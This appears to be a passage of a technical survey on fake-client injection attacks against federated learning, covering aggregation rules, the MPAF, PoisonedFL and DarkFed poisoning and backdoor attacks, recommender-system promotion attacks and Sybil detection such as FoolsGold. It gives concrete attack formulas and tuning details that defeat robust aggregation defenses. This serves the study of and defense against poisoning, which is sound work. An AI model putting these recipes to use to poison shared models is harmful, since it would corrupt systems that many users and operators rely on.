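# Fake-client injection attacks and device attestation in federated learning

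## Federated learning, fake clients and the problem of enrollment

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data, such as photos, messages or patient records, that stays on many separate devices. A server sends the current model to the devices, each device adjusts it using its own data, and the server merges the adjustments into a better shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and called the participating devices clients. Google uses it for the Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

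The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to take their contributions largely on trust. In phone-based systems, it also has very little information about who the clients are. An attacker can exploit this by creating and enrolling fake clients, which have no real users or data behind them. The usual aim is untargeted poisoning, which lowers the model's accuracy on inputs in general. The natural defense is an enrollment barrier, a check that a client must pass before the server accepts its contributions. The best-known example is device attestation, in which a phone presents signed evidence about its hardware and software. How much a barrier helps depends on how many fake clients the attacker needs, which depends on how the server selects clients and combines their contributions.

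### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how a round runs in Google's production system for Android phones. A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window, and the server picks a few hundred of them at random. It sends each one the current model and a plan, a set of instructions for the computation. The phone trains on its local data and sends back a model update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. If enough phones report in time, the server combines their updates and applies the result to the shared model; otherwise, it abandons the round and starts another.

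Avent and colleagues give typical sizes for such cross-device systems: a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds spread over one to ten days. They expect a given phone to take part in a training task only once, so nearly every round includes clients that are new to the server. Cross-silo systems are far smaller, typically with 2 to 100 clients. These clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, and each has a name and takes part in round after round.

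Fake clients are mainly a cross-device problem. Thirty hospitals that agree to train a model together can presumably check that the others exist, but a cross-device server does not address its clients by identifier. Google chose this deliberately because Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, which rules out a user login. This helps privacy but leaves the server with no record of which clients misbehaved earlier.

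### How the server combines updates

The formula by which the server turns many updates into one change is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, from McMahan and colleagues. If w is the current model, Δₖ the update from client k and eₖ the number of training examples on that client, the new model is

w + η · (Σ eₖΔₖ) / (Σ eₖ)

where η is a step size that the server sets. Clients with more data count for more. The server usually has only the client's word for eₖ, so a fake client with no examples can report as many as it likes unless the server caps the figure.

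Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant can force any weighted average of updates to any value. With n equally weighted clients, an attacker who wants the average to equal U sends nU minus the sum of the other clients' updates. Hitting U exactly requires knowing those updates, which is a strong assumption, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send an extremely large update without knowing the others.

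Norm bounding, or norm clipping, prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a very long update. The server sets a maximum length τ and replaces each update Δ by Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/τ), so that longer updates shrink to length τ and the rest pass unchanged. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested it as a defense in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* With clipping, an attacker who controls b of the n clients in a round can contribute at most bτ/n to a plain average. To raise that limit, the attacker needs to control a larger share of the clients, which fake clients can provide.

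Other rules are designed to discard outliers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two that treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction β of those values and averages the rest. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

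Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbors to prevent an attack that requires two attackers. If the server instead chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send an update so remote that it pulled the center of the whole set away from the honest group, and a second could send that center as its own update and be selected.

The guarantees for all of these rules depend on the attacker's share of the clients in a round. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, relative to the spread among honest updates. This figure can be finite only if attackers make up less than half of the round, and even then it is at least b/(n − 2b), where b is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients in the round. This lower bound is 0.125 when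 attackers are 10% of the round, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. Yin and colleagues found a similar limit on the final model. At least for strongly convex problems, no algorithm can avoid an error term that grows in proportion to the attacker's share.

The trimmed mean and Krum also require the server to set how many malicious updates to expect, and Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) note in *Fake or Compromised?* that this number is hard to estimate. Experiments often give the defender the correct number, but a real server with open enrollment doesn't know it, because the attacker decides how many malicious updates to send.

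The same three authors write that plain averaging is the only rule in practical use. That seems a little too strong, since *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) refers to production models trained with differential privacy, a technique that normally clips updates and adds random noise so that no single participant leaves a visible trace. But this doesn't show that medians or Krum are widely deployed.

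One reason may be secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the combined update. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 5 and 7 and share a mask of 100, the server receives 105 and −93 and learns only that the total is 12. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out partway through. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all work on individual updates, so they cannot be used with this protocol as it stands. Norm bounding can still work if each client proves cryptographically that its update is within the bound, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as unfinished research.

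### One party, many identities

The idea that one participant might pose as many is older than federated learning. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about peer-to-peer networks, distinguished entities, the real parties, from identities, the names under which they appear. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities to gain more influence than one participant should have. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

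A server acting on its own could demand proof of resources, for instance by making each newcomer solve a computational puzzle. But an attacker whose hardware can match the computing power of 500 of the weakest acceptable phones can pass as 500 phones. That limit holds only if every identity is tested at the same time. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another under new names, with no limit on the number of identities. Federated learning has this weakness because phones check in whenever they are idle and charging. Letting accepted clients vouch for new ones also fails, because once enough fake identities are in, they can vouch for any number of others.

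This matters for the aggregation rules above because their guarantees depend on the fraction of hostile identities. If each hostile party can present 100 identities, a rule that tolerates 10% hostile identities tolerates only about 0.1% hostile parties.

So some authority has to vouch for clients, though it can be an implicit one. Douceur gives the example of a computing platform that ties each machine to a cryptographic key built into its hardware, which makes everyone rely on the company behind the keys. Phone attestation is the same kind of authority, and it suits anonymous training because it can vouch for a device without naming the user. Douceur also warned that systems that rely on an implicit authority can lose their protection when somebody changes the underlying mechanism for unrelated reasons.

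The server operator can also mount a Sybil attack. Eichner and colleagues describe a dishonest operator who simulates every client but one and has the simulated clients submit zero, so that the aggregate is a single real user's contribution. Secure aggregation does not stop this. The remedy is for phones to verify the server, the reverse of the check needed to stop fake clients from poisoning the model.

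### Fake clients and compromised clients

An attacker can enter a training run by fabricating a client or by taking over a genuine one, meaning a real user's device or a real institution that takes part with its own data. A genuine client that has been taken over is called a compromised client, and it differs from a fake one in what the attacker needs to obtain it and what the attacker gains from it.

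To compromise a phone, an attacker must use malware or phishing, or buy access from someone who already controls infected devices, and then stay hidden from the device's security software. Many infected devices will not run the right app. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that one in a hundred does, so 100 compromised clients require 10,000 infected devices. Creating a fake client takes much less effort. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points to Android emulators, free programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer. One machine can run many emulators at once, and the attacker fully controls each one, with no owner to notice anything odd.

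What the extra effort buys is data. With real training examples, the attacker can compute the update that an honest client would have sent, then distort it as far as the aggregation rule will let through. A fake client gets only what the server sends to every selected participant, the current shared model. Mozaffari and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with the median as the aggregation rule. When 10% of clients were malicious, compromised ones cut the model's accuracy to 33.1% and fake ones to 49.0%. But at 20%, fake clients alone brought it down to 32.8%. In that experiment, then, twice the share made up for having no data, and doubling the share is easy if enrollment is open. (An attacker can also mix the two, compromising a handful of clients and using their data to equip a crowd of fake ones.)

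Researchers disagree about how many clients of either kind a real attacker could field, and part of the confusion comes from how they count.

### Counting fake clients

The malicious share f is the number of attacker-controlled clients divided by all clients, attacker-controlled ones included. Fake clients enlarge the total as they join. With N genuine clients and M fake ones, f = M/(N + M), and solving for M gives

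M = fN / (1 − f)

If there are 1,000 genuine clients, an attacker must add about 111 fake ones to control 10% of the total. An attacker who compromises existing clients would need only 100, because the total doesn't grow. This difference increases quickly as the attacker's share rises.

| Malicious share | Fake clients needed, 100 genuine | 1,000 genuine | 10 million genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 101,010 |
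| 10% | 11 | 111 | 1,111,111 |
| 20% | 25 | 250 | 2,500,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

Some papers, including Cao and Gong's, give the number of fake clients as a percentage of genuine clients only. Their "10%" means 100 fake clients added to 1,000 genuine ones, which is 9.1% of all clients, and their "25%" is 20% of all clients. These figures need to be converted before they are compared with those from Mozaffari and colleagues, who divide by the total number of clients.

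The malicious share is the attacker's fraction of the whole client population, but the aggregation rule handles only the clients selected for a given round. The attacker's fraction of those clients, the round share, varies from round to round because selection is random. Sun and colleagues model the number of attackers in a round with a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back. If the server picks 100 clients from a large population with a 1% malicious share, more than a third of rounds will contain no attacker. In small rounds, chance can also give attackers a majority. With 25 clients per round and a 30% malicious share, this happens in roughly one round in 60, or about 30 rounds in a run of 2,000, and no aggregation rule offers any guarantee in those rounds.

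Selection may also systematically favor the attacker. The server draws from the phones that have checked in, and a genuine phone checks in only when it is idle, charging and on a suitable network. An emulator can claim to meet all three conditions around the clock. If genuine phones were available a tenth of the time and fake clients always were, 101,010 fake clients among 10 million genuine ones, or 1% of the total, would make up about 9% of the average round.

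## How fake clients poison a model without training data

A fake client has no data and receives only the shared model, but an attacker who runs many fake clients can combine the copies they receive into a record of how the model changes from round to round. Cao and Gong designed their attack for someone who has only that record and doesn't know any genuine client's data or updates, the server's aggregation rule, or its step size η.

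If the server simply averages client updates, even an attacker with no training data can easily ruin the model with one enormous update. The attack is harder when the server clips updates or discards outliers, because the attacker can then change the model only slightly in each round. Those small changes have to add up over hundreds or thousands of rounds.

### Random noise and reversed history

In the simplest attack, each fake client sends noise, drawing a random value for every model parameter and multiplying it by a large factor λ. A slightly more sophisticated attack uses past models. If wₜ is the model at the start of round t, then wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the model's last step, and late in training it is also a fair guess at the next one. The fake clients send −λ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) to push the model backwards. Cao and Gong call these the random attack and the history attack, and used both as baselines.

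Both baselines worked against plain averaging, where adding 10 fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones reduced the model to random guessing. They did little against the trimmed mean. On Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 customer types, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. In *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defenses, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise describe random noise as an attack that requires few resources and that Krum and the median can handle.

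Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean, and all 100 fake clients send an enormous positive value for some parameter. The server drops the 100 largest values, which are all fake, and the 100 smallest, which all come from genuine clients. It then averages the remaining 900 genuine values. If the genuine values follow a bell curve, this average is about 0.2 standard deviations too high because the low end is missing. The attacker therefore moves the parameter only slightly and must repeat the attack many times to have much effect.

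Random noise changes direction every round, so the model follows a random walk, and after 200 rounds it has drifted by about 14 steps (the square root of 200) instead of 200. If each fake client draws its own noise, roughly half of them push a given parameter up and half push it down, so much of the effect cancels within a single round. The history attack pushes against the model's last step, which includes the attack's own effect, so fake clients that push a parameter up in one round tend to push it back down in the next.

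Cao and Gong suspected this kind of cancellation but did not measure it. They designed their own attack, MPAF, to avoid it.

### MPAF: dragging the model toward a bad one

The attacker first picks a base model w′, which has the same architecture as the shared model but low accuracy. A randomly initialized model will do. The aim is to bring the final model as close to w′ as possible, in other words to minimize ‖w_T − w′‖ after T rounds. Planning the whole run in advance is impossible because it depends on what genuine clients will send later, so MPAF simply aims at w′ in every round. Each fake client sends

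λ(w′ − wₜ)

where the subtraction gives the direction and λ makes the update large.

The effect under plain averaging is easy to derive. Let r be the round share and h the average update from genuine clients. The server computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η[(1 − r)h + rλ(w′ − wₜ)]

and subtracting w′ from both sides gives

wₜ₊₁ − w′ = (1 − ηrλ)(wₜ − w′) + η(1 − r)h

If ηrλ is 0.1, the fake clients close a tenth of the gap to w′ in each round, while the genuine clients' updates pull the model back toward a useful one. But Cao and Gong set λ to a million. With their step size of 0.01 and 10 fake clients among 1,000 genuine ones, ηrλ is about 99. The model overshoots w′ and lands about 98 times as far away on the other side, and the next round takes it even farther. The collapse under averaging therefore comes more from the model's parameters growing out of control than from steering the model toward w′,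 which is why noise works just as well there.

With the trimmed mean, making a fake value larger has no further effect once it lies outside the range of genuine values, and only its direction matters. This is consistent with Cao and Gong's experiments, in which accuracy under the trimmed mean fell at first as λ increased, then stayed almost flat once λ reached about 1.

The experiments used 1,000 genuine clients and three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Purchase. By default, they added 100 fake clients, included every client in every round, and averaged the results of 20 runs. With plain averaging, 10 fake clients, or 1% of the number of genuine ones, were enough to reduce the model to random guessing on all three datasets. With the trimmed mean, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32 percentage points with 100 fake clients (9.1% of all clients) and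 by 49 points with 250 (20%), even though the server had the unrealistic advantage of knowing exactly how many values to trim. Selecting only some of the clients in each round, down to 1% of them, made little difference, presumably because fake clients still made up the same share of each round on average.

Cao and Gong also combined the trimmed mean with norm bounding on Fashion-MNIST. Without an attack or clipping, accuracy was 0.85. Under attack, the best clipping limit they tried gave 0.68. Tightening the limit narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but partly because it also clipped honest updates, which made the unattacked model less accurate.

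Mozaffari and colleagues found another weakness of a fixed limit on update length. Genuine clients' updates shrink as a model converges, and in a run on CIFAR-10 they eventually became shorter than the limit. The fake updates always exceeded the limit, so the server always shortened them to exactly that length. After about round 1,500 of 2,000, each fake client therefore had more influence on the average than a genuine one.

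### PoisonedFL: pushing in one fixed direction

MPAF always pushes the global model toward the same target, w′, but the direction in which it pushes a given parameter can change. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) counted how many parameters had a fake update whose sign changed from one round to the next. The sign determines whether the attack tries to raise or lower the parameter. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, more than 35% of the signs changed in every round. The sign of w′ − wₜ, and therefore of the fake update, changes exactly when a parameter crosses its value in w′, so the attack pushes parameters that have reached their target back and forth across it.

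The same experiment included an older attack that relies on genuine clients' updates. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the signs in the attack's updates changed each round, and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40% and the model recovered. This is fairly good evidence that cancellation is what limits these attacks, though it comes from one dataset and one aggregation rule.

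Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, avoids the problem by always pushing the model in the same direction. This works because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the attacker doesn't need a bad model to aim for.

Before the attack starts, the attacker chooses its direction by picking +1 or −1 at random for every parameter. All fake clients use the resulting sign vector s in every round.

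**Choosing the size for each parameter.** Giving every parameter the same size would make the fake updates look unlike genuine ones, so the attacker estimates a realistic pattern from past models. Let G = wₜ − wₜ₋₁ be the last step of the shared model and p the update that the fake clients sent in that round. The attacker scales p to the same length as G and subtracts it:

u = G − (‖G‖ / ‖p‖) · p

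What is left serves as an estimate of the genuine clients' contribution. It is a crude one, since the attacker doesn't know how much of G really came from the fake clients. Taking absolute values and dividing by the length gives v = |u| / ‖u‖, a pattern of sizes with total length 1. The new fake update multiplies this pattern by the fixed signs, parameter by parameter:

c · ‖G‖ · (v ⊙ s)

So the overall length follows the length of the model's last step, multiplied by a factor c that starts at 8.

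**Checking whether the attack is getting through.** A server that discards whole updates may throw out the fake ones if they are too long. The attacker can't see this happen, so in each round it takes the model's total change over the past 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by s. If the server had discarded every fake update, s would be unrelated to the change, and the count would follow a binomial distribution with probability one half, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If a count this high would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, the attacker concludes that the attack is working and leaves c unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

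This test is very sensitive for large models. With a million parameters, chance alone would produce an average of 500,000 matches with a standard deviation of 500, so about 501,160 matches, or 50.12%, count as success. The attacker therefore shrinks the updates only when they have almost no effect on the model.

#### Results and smaller shares

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so 16.7% of clients were malicious, and the server selected 10% of all clients in each round. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL against plain averaging and eight defenses on five datasets. It raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the final model was close to random guessing or worse. The difference from MPAF is visible on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

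| Aggregation rule, CIFAR-10 | Error without attack | Error under MPAF | Error under PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 37.0% | 80.1% |

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset and favors updates that resemble the server's own. FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and drops suspicious groups. MPAF has no effect on FLTrust, FLAME or Multi-Krum, because its enormous updates are easy to reject as a whole. On the Purchase dataset, about 32% of PoisonedFL's updates passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME, which was enough for the attack to work because they all pushed the model in the same direction.

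Xie and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately. Replacing the adaptive length with a factor of 100,000 worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less well against Multi-Krum. Using equal sizes for all parameters weakened the attack against Multi-Krum and FLTrust. So the fixed direction seems to be enough against rules that clip or trim, but the size estimates matter against rules that reject whole updates.

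The most resistant combination of defense and dataset was FLAME on Purchase, where the error rate rose from 12.3% to 28.1%. With the trimmed mean on the same dataset, PoisonedFL raised the error rate to 53.9%. An older attack reached 70.0%, but it had access to every genuine client's update.

To test smaller attacks, Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine ones. More fake clients did more damage, but at 5%, or 60 fake clients among 1,200 genuine ones, PoisonedFL already broke every defense except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

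The attack is easier in this setup than it would be against a large phone-based system, partly because clients return very often. The MNIST runs lasted 6,000 rounds with 10% of clients selected each time, so each client took part about 600 times, and the 240 fake clients filled roughly 144,000 places. The attacker could fill those places with different fake clients instead of returning ones, since they only need to share s and the attacker's record, but would then need far more of them.

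The attacker also almost certainly saw every version of the model, because about 24 fake clients took part in each round. PoisonedFL needs two successive models to compute G. If 1% of clients were fake and 100 clients took part in each round, at least one fake client would be present in about 63% of rounds, and in both of two successive rounds only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the attacker would have to use older information.

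### Giving fake clients data

An attacker who lacks training data can also generate it. An early example, *Fabricated Flips* (2022), produces synthetic training data without any real examples by adding an extra layer to the training process.

The paper argues that an attacker who doesn't need to collect data can automate the attack and run it against many training tasks at once.

Xie and colleagues also tested older attacks that normally need genuine clients' updates. Instead of those updates, they gave the fake clients training images reconstructed from the first 40 versions of the shared model. The images were reasonably good, since a classifier trained on them misread only 9.94% of real MNIST test digits. But with the median as the aggregation rule, the two attacks they tested left the shared model's error rate at 4.71% and 4.79%, compared with 4.72% with no attack. Even with every genuine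 client's real update, the same attacks raised the error rate to only about 8.5%. The poor results were therefore mostly due to the attacks themselves, and better data could not have helped much.

The hybrid attack of Mozaffari and colleagues uses synthetic data much more effectively. The attacker compromises a few genuine clients, between one and five out of 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and copies their images to train a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. The attacker then generates five images per class for every fake client and divides them unevenly among the fake clients to imitate how real data varies between users.

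In each round, 25 of the fake clients train on their synthetic images as honest clients would. The average of their updates, a, serves as an estimate of what the genuine clients are sending. The attacker then picks a harmful direction ω and sends

a + γω

from all malicious clients, where γ is as large as the aggregation rule will tolerate. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker simulates the rule and searches for the γ that moves its output furthest from a. Against Multi-Krum, the search looks for the largest γ at which the rule still selects the malicious updates.

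The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation. Accuracy was 76.05% without an attack, and random guessing would give 10%. The clients in the "fake only" row used MPAF.

| Malicious clients | 5% malicious share | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake only | 63.94% | 49.04% | 32.78% | 25.41% |
| Fake plus 1 compromised | 49.08% | 33.53% | 13.29% | 10.03% |
| Fake plus 3 compromised | 48.85% | 34.36% | 11.71% | 10.00% |
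| Fake plus 5 compromised | 48.65% | 33.48% | 11.49% | 10.00% |
| All compromised | 48.01% | 33.10% | 10.61% | 10.00% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first compromised client. The differences between one, three and five compromised clients are too small to mean much, since results at a 20% share varied by about six points between runs. The first client's effect is surprising given how little data it supplied. It had no images for three of the ten classes and only one picture of an airplane, which the generator memorized and reproduced with some noise.

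Adding compromised clients to the fake ones strengthens the attack most against Multi-Krum. When 10% of clients were malicious, fake clients alone lowered accuracy by 1.32 points. Adding one compromised client increased the drop to 35.2 points, and adding five increased it to 47.79. When all the malicious clients were compromised, the drop was 49.29 points. The attack gained least against norm bounding. With that defense's stricter limit, accuracy was 78.86% without an attack, 52.52% with fake clients only, and 49.46% with one compromised client added.

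The generator is essential to the attack. When Mozaffari and colleagues instead gave the fake clients copies of five compromised clients' images, the median lost only 10.96 points at a 10% share, compared with 42.57 points for generated images. MPAF, which uses no data, caused a larger loss than the copies, at 27.01 points. Their explanation is that copied data produces updates that are too similar to each other, which leaves the attacker little room to search for a harmful one.

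An attacker may not need to compromise anyone. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that public data can replace the stolen images if it resembles what clients hold. This seems plausible for everyday photos and less so for a company's proprietary records.

For MPAF, these results agree quite well with those of Xie and colleagues, who measured an accuracy of about 39% with the median on CIFAR-10 at a 16.7% share. That falls between the 49% and 33% in the table. Both groups also found that Multi-Krum stops MPAF almost completely. Their results differ for attacks that use genuine updates. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still about 49% under a close variant of the attack in the bottom row, even though the attacker had access to every genuine client's update. The two groups used different models, round sizes and divisions of the data, so it is hard to say which difference explains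 the disagreement.

The damage also depends heavily on the task. With fake clients at a 20% share, the median lost only 5.81 points on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, compared with 43.27 on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors without the task's data

A model with a backdoor classifies ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer of the attacker's choice when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image. Backdoors are harder to notice than untargeted poisoning because overall accuracy barely changes. They may also seem to require real data, since the attacker has to preserve the model's normal behavior while adding the backdoor.

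Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) showed in *DarkFed* that fake clients can poison a model using unrelated data. The fake clients train on a "shadow" dataset, such as pictures of traffic signs when the real task is recognizing animals and vehicles. They train the new model to produce the same output scores as the current shared model on clean shadow images, which keeps its behavior close to what it was without needing correct labels. They also train it to produce the attacker's target class on shadow images with the trigger. This depends mainly on the trigger, so the rest of the image hardly matters.

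Even pictures of pure noise worked. In a test on a single CIFAR-10 model, attacks using traffic signs caused the model to assign 99.81% of triggered images to the target class. The rate was 98.36% for noise with widely varying pixel values and 79.63% for noise with less variation.

To get past defenses, the fake clients also optimize their updates to look ordinary in three ways:

- They keep the update short, which helps against norm bounding.
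- They predict the next shared model from past ones and match the angle that a genuine update would typically make with that predicted step.
- They keep their updates from resembling each other too closely, because some defenses look for groups of clients that all push the same way.

Li and colleagues tested this with 80 genuine clients and 20 fake ones, starting from a nearly trained model. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate came close to 100% within about 20 rounds under plain averaging and each of four defenses, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. With FLAME as the defense, the success rate was still at least 94.30% on all three datasets when fake clients made up 5% of the total.

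The paper also reports that two earlier backdoor attacks using real task data had success rates of about 98% and 99% against norm bounding when attackers made up 20% of clients. Both rates fell to about 0.5% when attackers made up 1%. Li and colleagues used fake clients to raise the attackers' share, and the lowest share they tested with fake clients was 5%. Their result therefore depends on being able to enroll the fake clients.

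More recent attacks are designed to work with fewer clients or without real client data. *DOPA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that needs only one client and no real client data. The attack simulates the different paths that training might take on different clients' data and looks for a trigger that works along all of them. If the attack works in realistic systems, limiting the number of fake clients would protect much less against backdoors than against untargeted poisoning. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still uses many fake clients but gives them artificial data, because earlier Sybil attacks often relied on sharing real clients' data, which is resource-intensive and impractical where privacy rules are strict.

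### Fake users in recommender systems

Fake clients usually need to make up a sizable share of all clients, and recommender systems are the main exception. In a federated recommender, each user and each item, such as a film or a restaurant, has a list of numbers called an embedding. The product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts how much the user will like the item. Users keep their own embeddings on their devices, while the server shares the item embeddings with everyone and updates them from users' contributions.

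*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PoisonFRS, an attack that uses this structure to promote an item of the attacker's choice. The attack needs only the item embeddings that the server sends out. The attacker first guesses which items are popular. Since most items are unpopular, the average of all embeddings should resemble an unpopular item's, and the items that differ most from it are probably popular. The attack picks the five items whose embeddings have the smallest inner product with the average.

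It then averages those five embeddings and multiplies the result by 10 to get a target embedding for the promoted item. In every round, the fake users send the difference between the target and the item's current embedding. They also send updates for up to 59 other items, to look more like real users and to stop those items from gradually overtaking the promoted one.

On a Yelp dataset with 14,575 users, about seven fake users (0.05% of the total) put the item into the top five recommendations of 73% of the users who had not yet interacted with it. Replacing plain averaging with the median lowered this to 70%. On a smaller dataset from the game store Steam, with 3,753 users, about one fake user (0.03%) was enough to reach 98%.

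So few fake users are enough because the server combines updates separately for each item, and only users who have interacted with an item send an update for it. If three genuine users have rated a restaurant, four fake users are a majority for that restaurant, however many people use the system. Yin, Xu and colleagues always promoted the item with the fewest ratings. On a film dataset with 69,878 users, with the server taking the median of the updates, 0.03% fake users got the item to 38% of the audience and 0.05% got it to 99%. One would expect such a jump when the attacker gains a majority. Promoting an item that already has thousands of ratings would presumably take many more fake accounts.

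Earlier attacks on recommenders often needed information that an outsider would struggle to get. *Spattack* (2025), which targets particular subgroups of users, notes that some of these attacks assumed access to the complete history of user interactions. PoisonFRS doesn't need that history, so enrolling fake clients is one of the few obstacles left for an attacker.

### How large a share the experiments assume

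Outside recommender systems, most of these results assume that attackers control a far larger share of clients than researchers consider it realistic to compromise in production. Cao and Gong cite 0.01% as an example of a realistic share, and Li and colleagues put it at 1% or less. *XFED* (2026) states that a successful attack in a real system typically requires about 20% of clients. The table shows what some of the smaller successful attacks would require in a system with 10 million genuine clients if the share needed stayed the same.

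| Attack and result | Malicious share | Fake clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| MPAF, plain averaging, random guessing | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| PoisonedFL, most defenses broken on CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 500,000 |
| DarkFed, backdoor success of at least 94% | 5% | about 526,000 |
| MPAF, trimmed mean, 32 points lost on Purchase | 9.1% | 1,000,000 |

The 1% in the first row is probably more than an attacker needs. It is not a threshold in MPAF's formula, and under plain averaging without clipping, a much smaller group could do the same damage by choosing a larger λ, as long as the server selects at least one of its members. The share of fake clients matters in the other rows because those defenses limit what each client can do.

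Under norm bounding with a clipping limit of τ, a malicious share r of the clients can move the model by at most rτ per round if the server applies the average in full. At PoisonedFL's default share of 16.7%, malicious clients that always push in the same direction can move it by up to 1,000τ over 6,000 rounds. At a share of 0.01%, the total is at most 0.6τ, which is less than the maximum length of one clipped update, and genuine clients have all 6,000 rounds to correct it.

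The 0.01% figure is for compromised clients, however, and the argument for fake clients is that an attacker can easily create enough of them to exceed it. Researchers disagree on whether that works in practice. Mozaffari and colleagues consider large-scale injection impossible in well-protected applications such as Gboard and Siri, but possible in those built on third-party software. *XFED* uses compromised clients because fake ones have to get past client verification. In its attack, each compromised client crafts its malicious update without communicating with the others.

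## Why inspecting updates does not reliably expose fake clients

If anyone can enroll, the server has to find fake clients by examining what they send. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean look for updates that differ from the majority. FoolsGold, which was designed to stop Sybil attacks, looks for clients whose updates are too similar. An attacker who chooses both the number of fake clients and the content of their updates can defeat either approach.

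### Why honest updates are hard to recognize

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) explains why a server has little evidence for telling fake clients from honest ones. Honest clients hold different data, so their updates point in different directions, and a client with unusual data can look like an attacker. Each client also trains on small random batches, so its updates vary from round to round. The server usually has no test data for checking updates. FLTrust avoids that problem by giving the server a small clean dataset, but for a medical model this would mean collecting patient records centrally, which federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

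Attackers can also make their updates look ordinary. PoisonedFL got many of its updates past detectors, and *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports effective poisoning with updates that are statistically consistent with honest ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defenses against 15 attacks and found almost none that were robust when clients' data differed. In that setting, only FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy or more against attacks that manipulate updates directly, while the next best defenses averaged about 66%.

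### FoolsGold: looking for clients that are too similar

Fung and colleagues first showed how few Sybils a targeted attack needs. They divided MNIST among ten honest clients, each holding all the images of one digit, and added Sybils that held images of 1s labeled as 7s. The final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two. The rate was higher with two because they outnumbered the only client with correctly labeled 1s.

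FoolsGold assumes that Sybils with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data do. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that client i has sent so far to get a history Hᵢ. This evens out the randomness of single rounds.
2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ = Hᵢ · Hⱼ / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖), which is 1 for histories that point the same way and 0 for histories at right angles. Making an update longer or shorter does not change its direction, so Sybils cannot hide that way.
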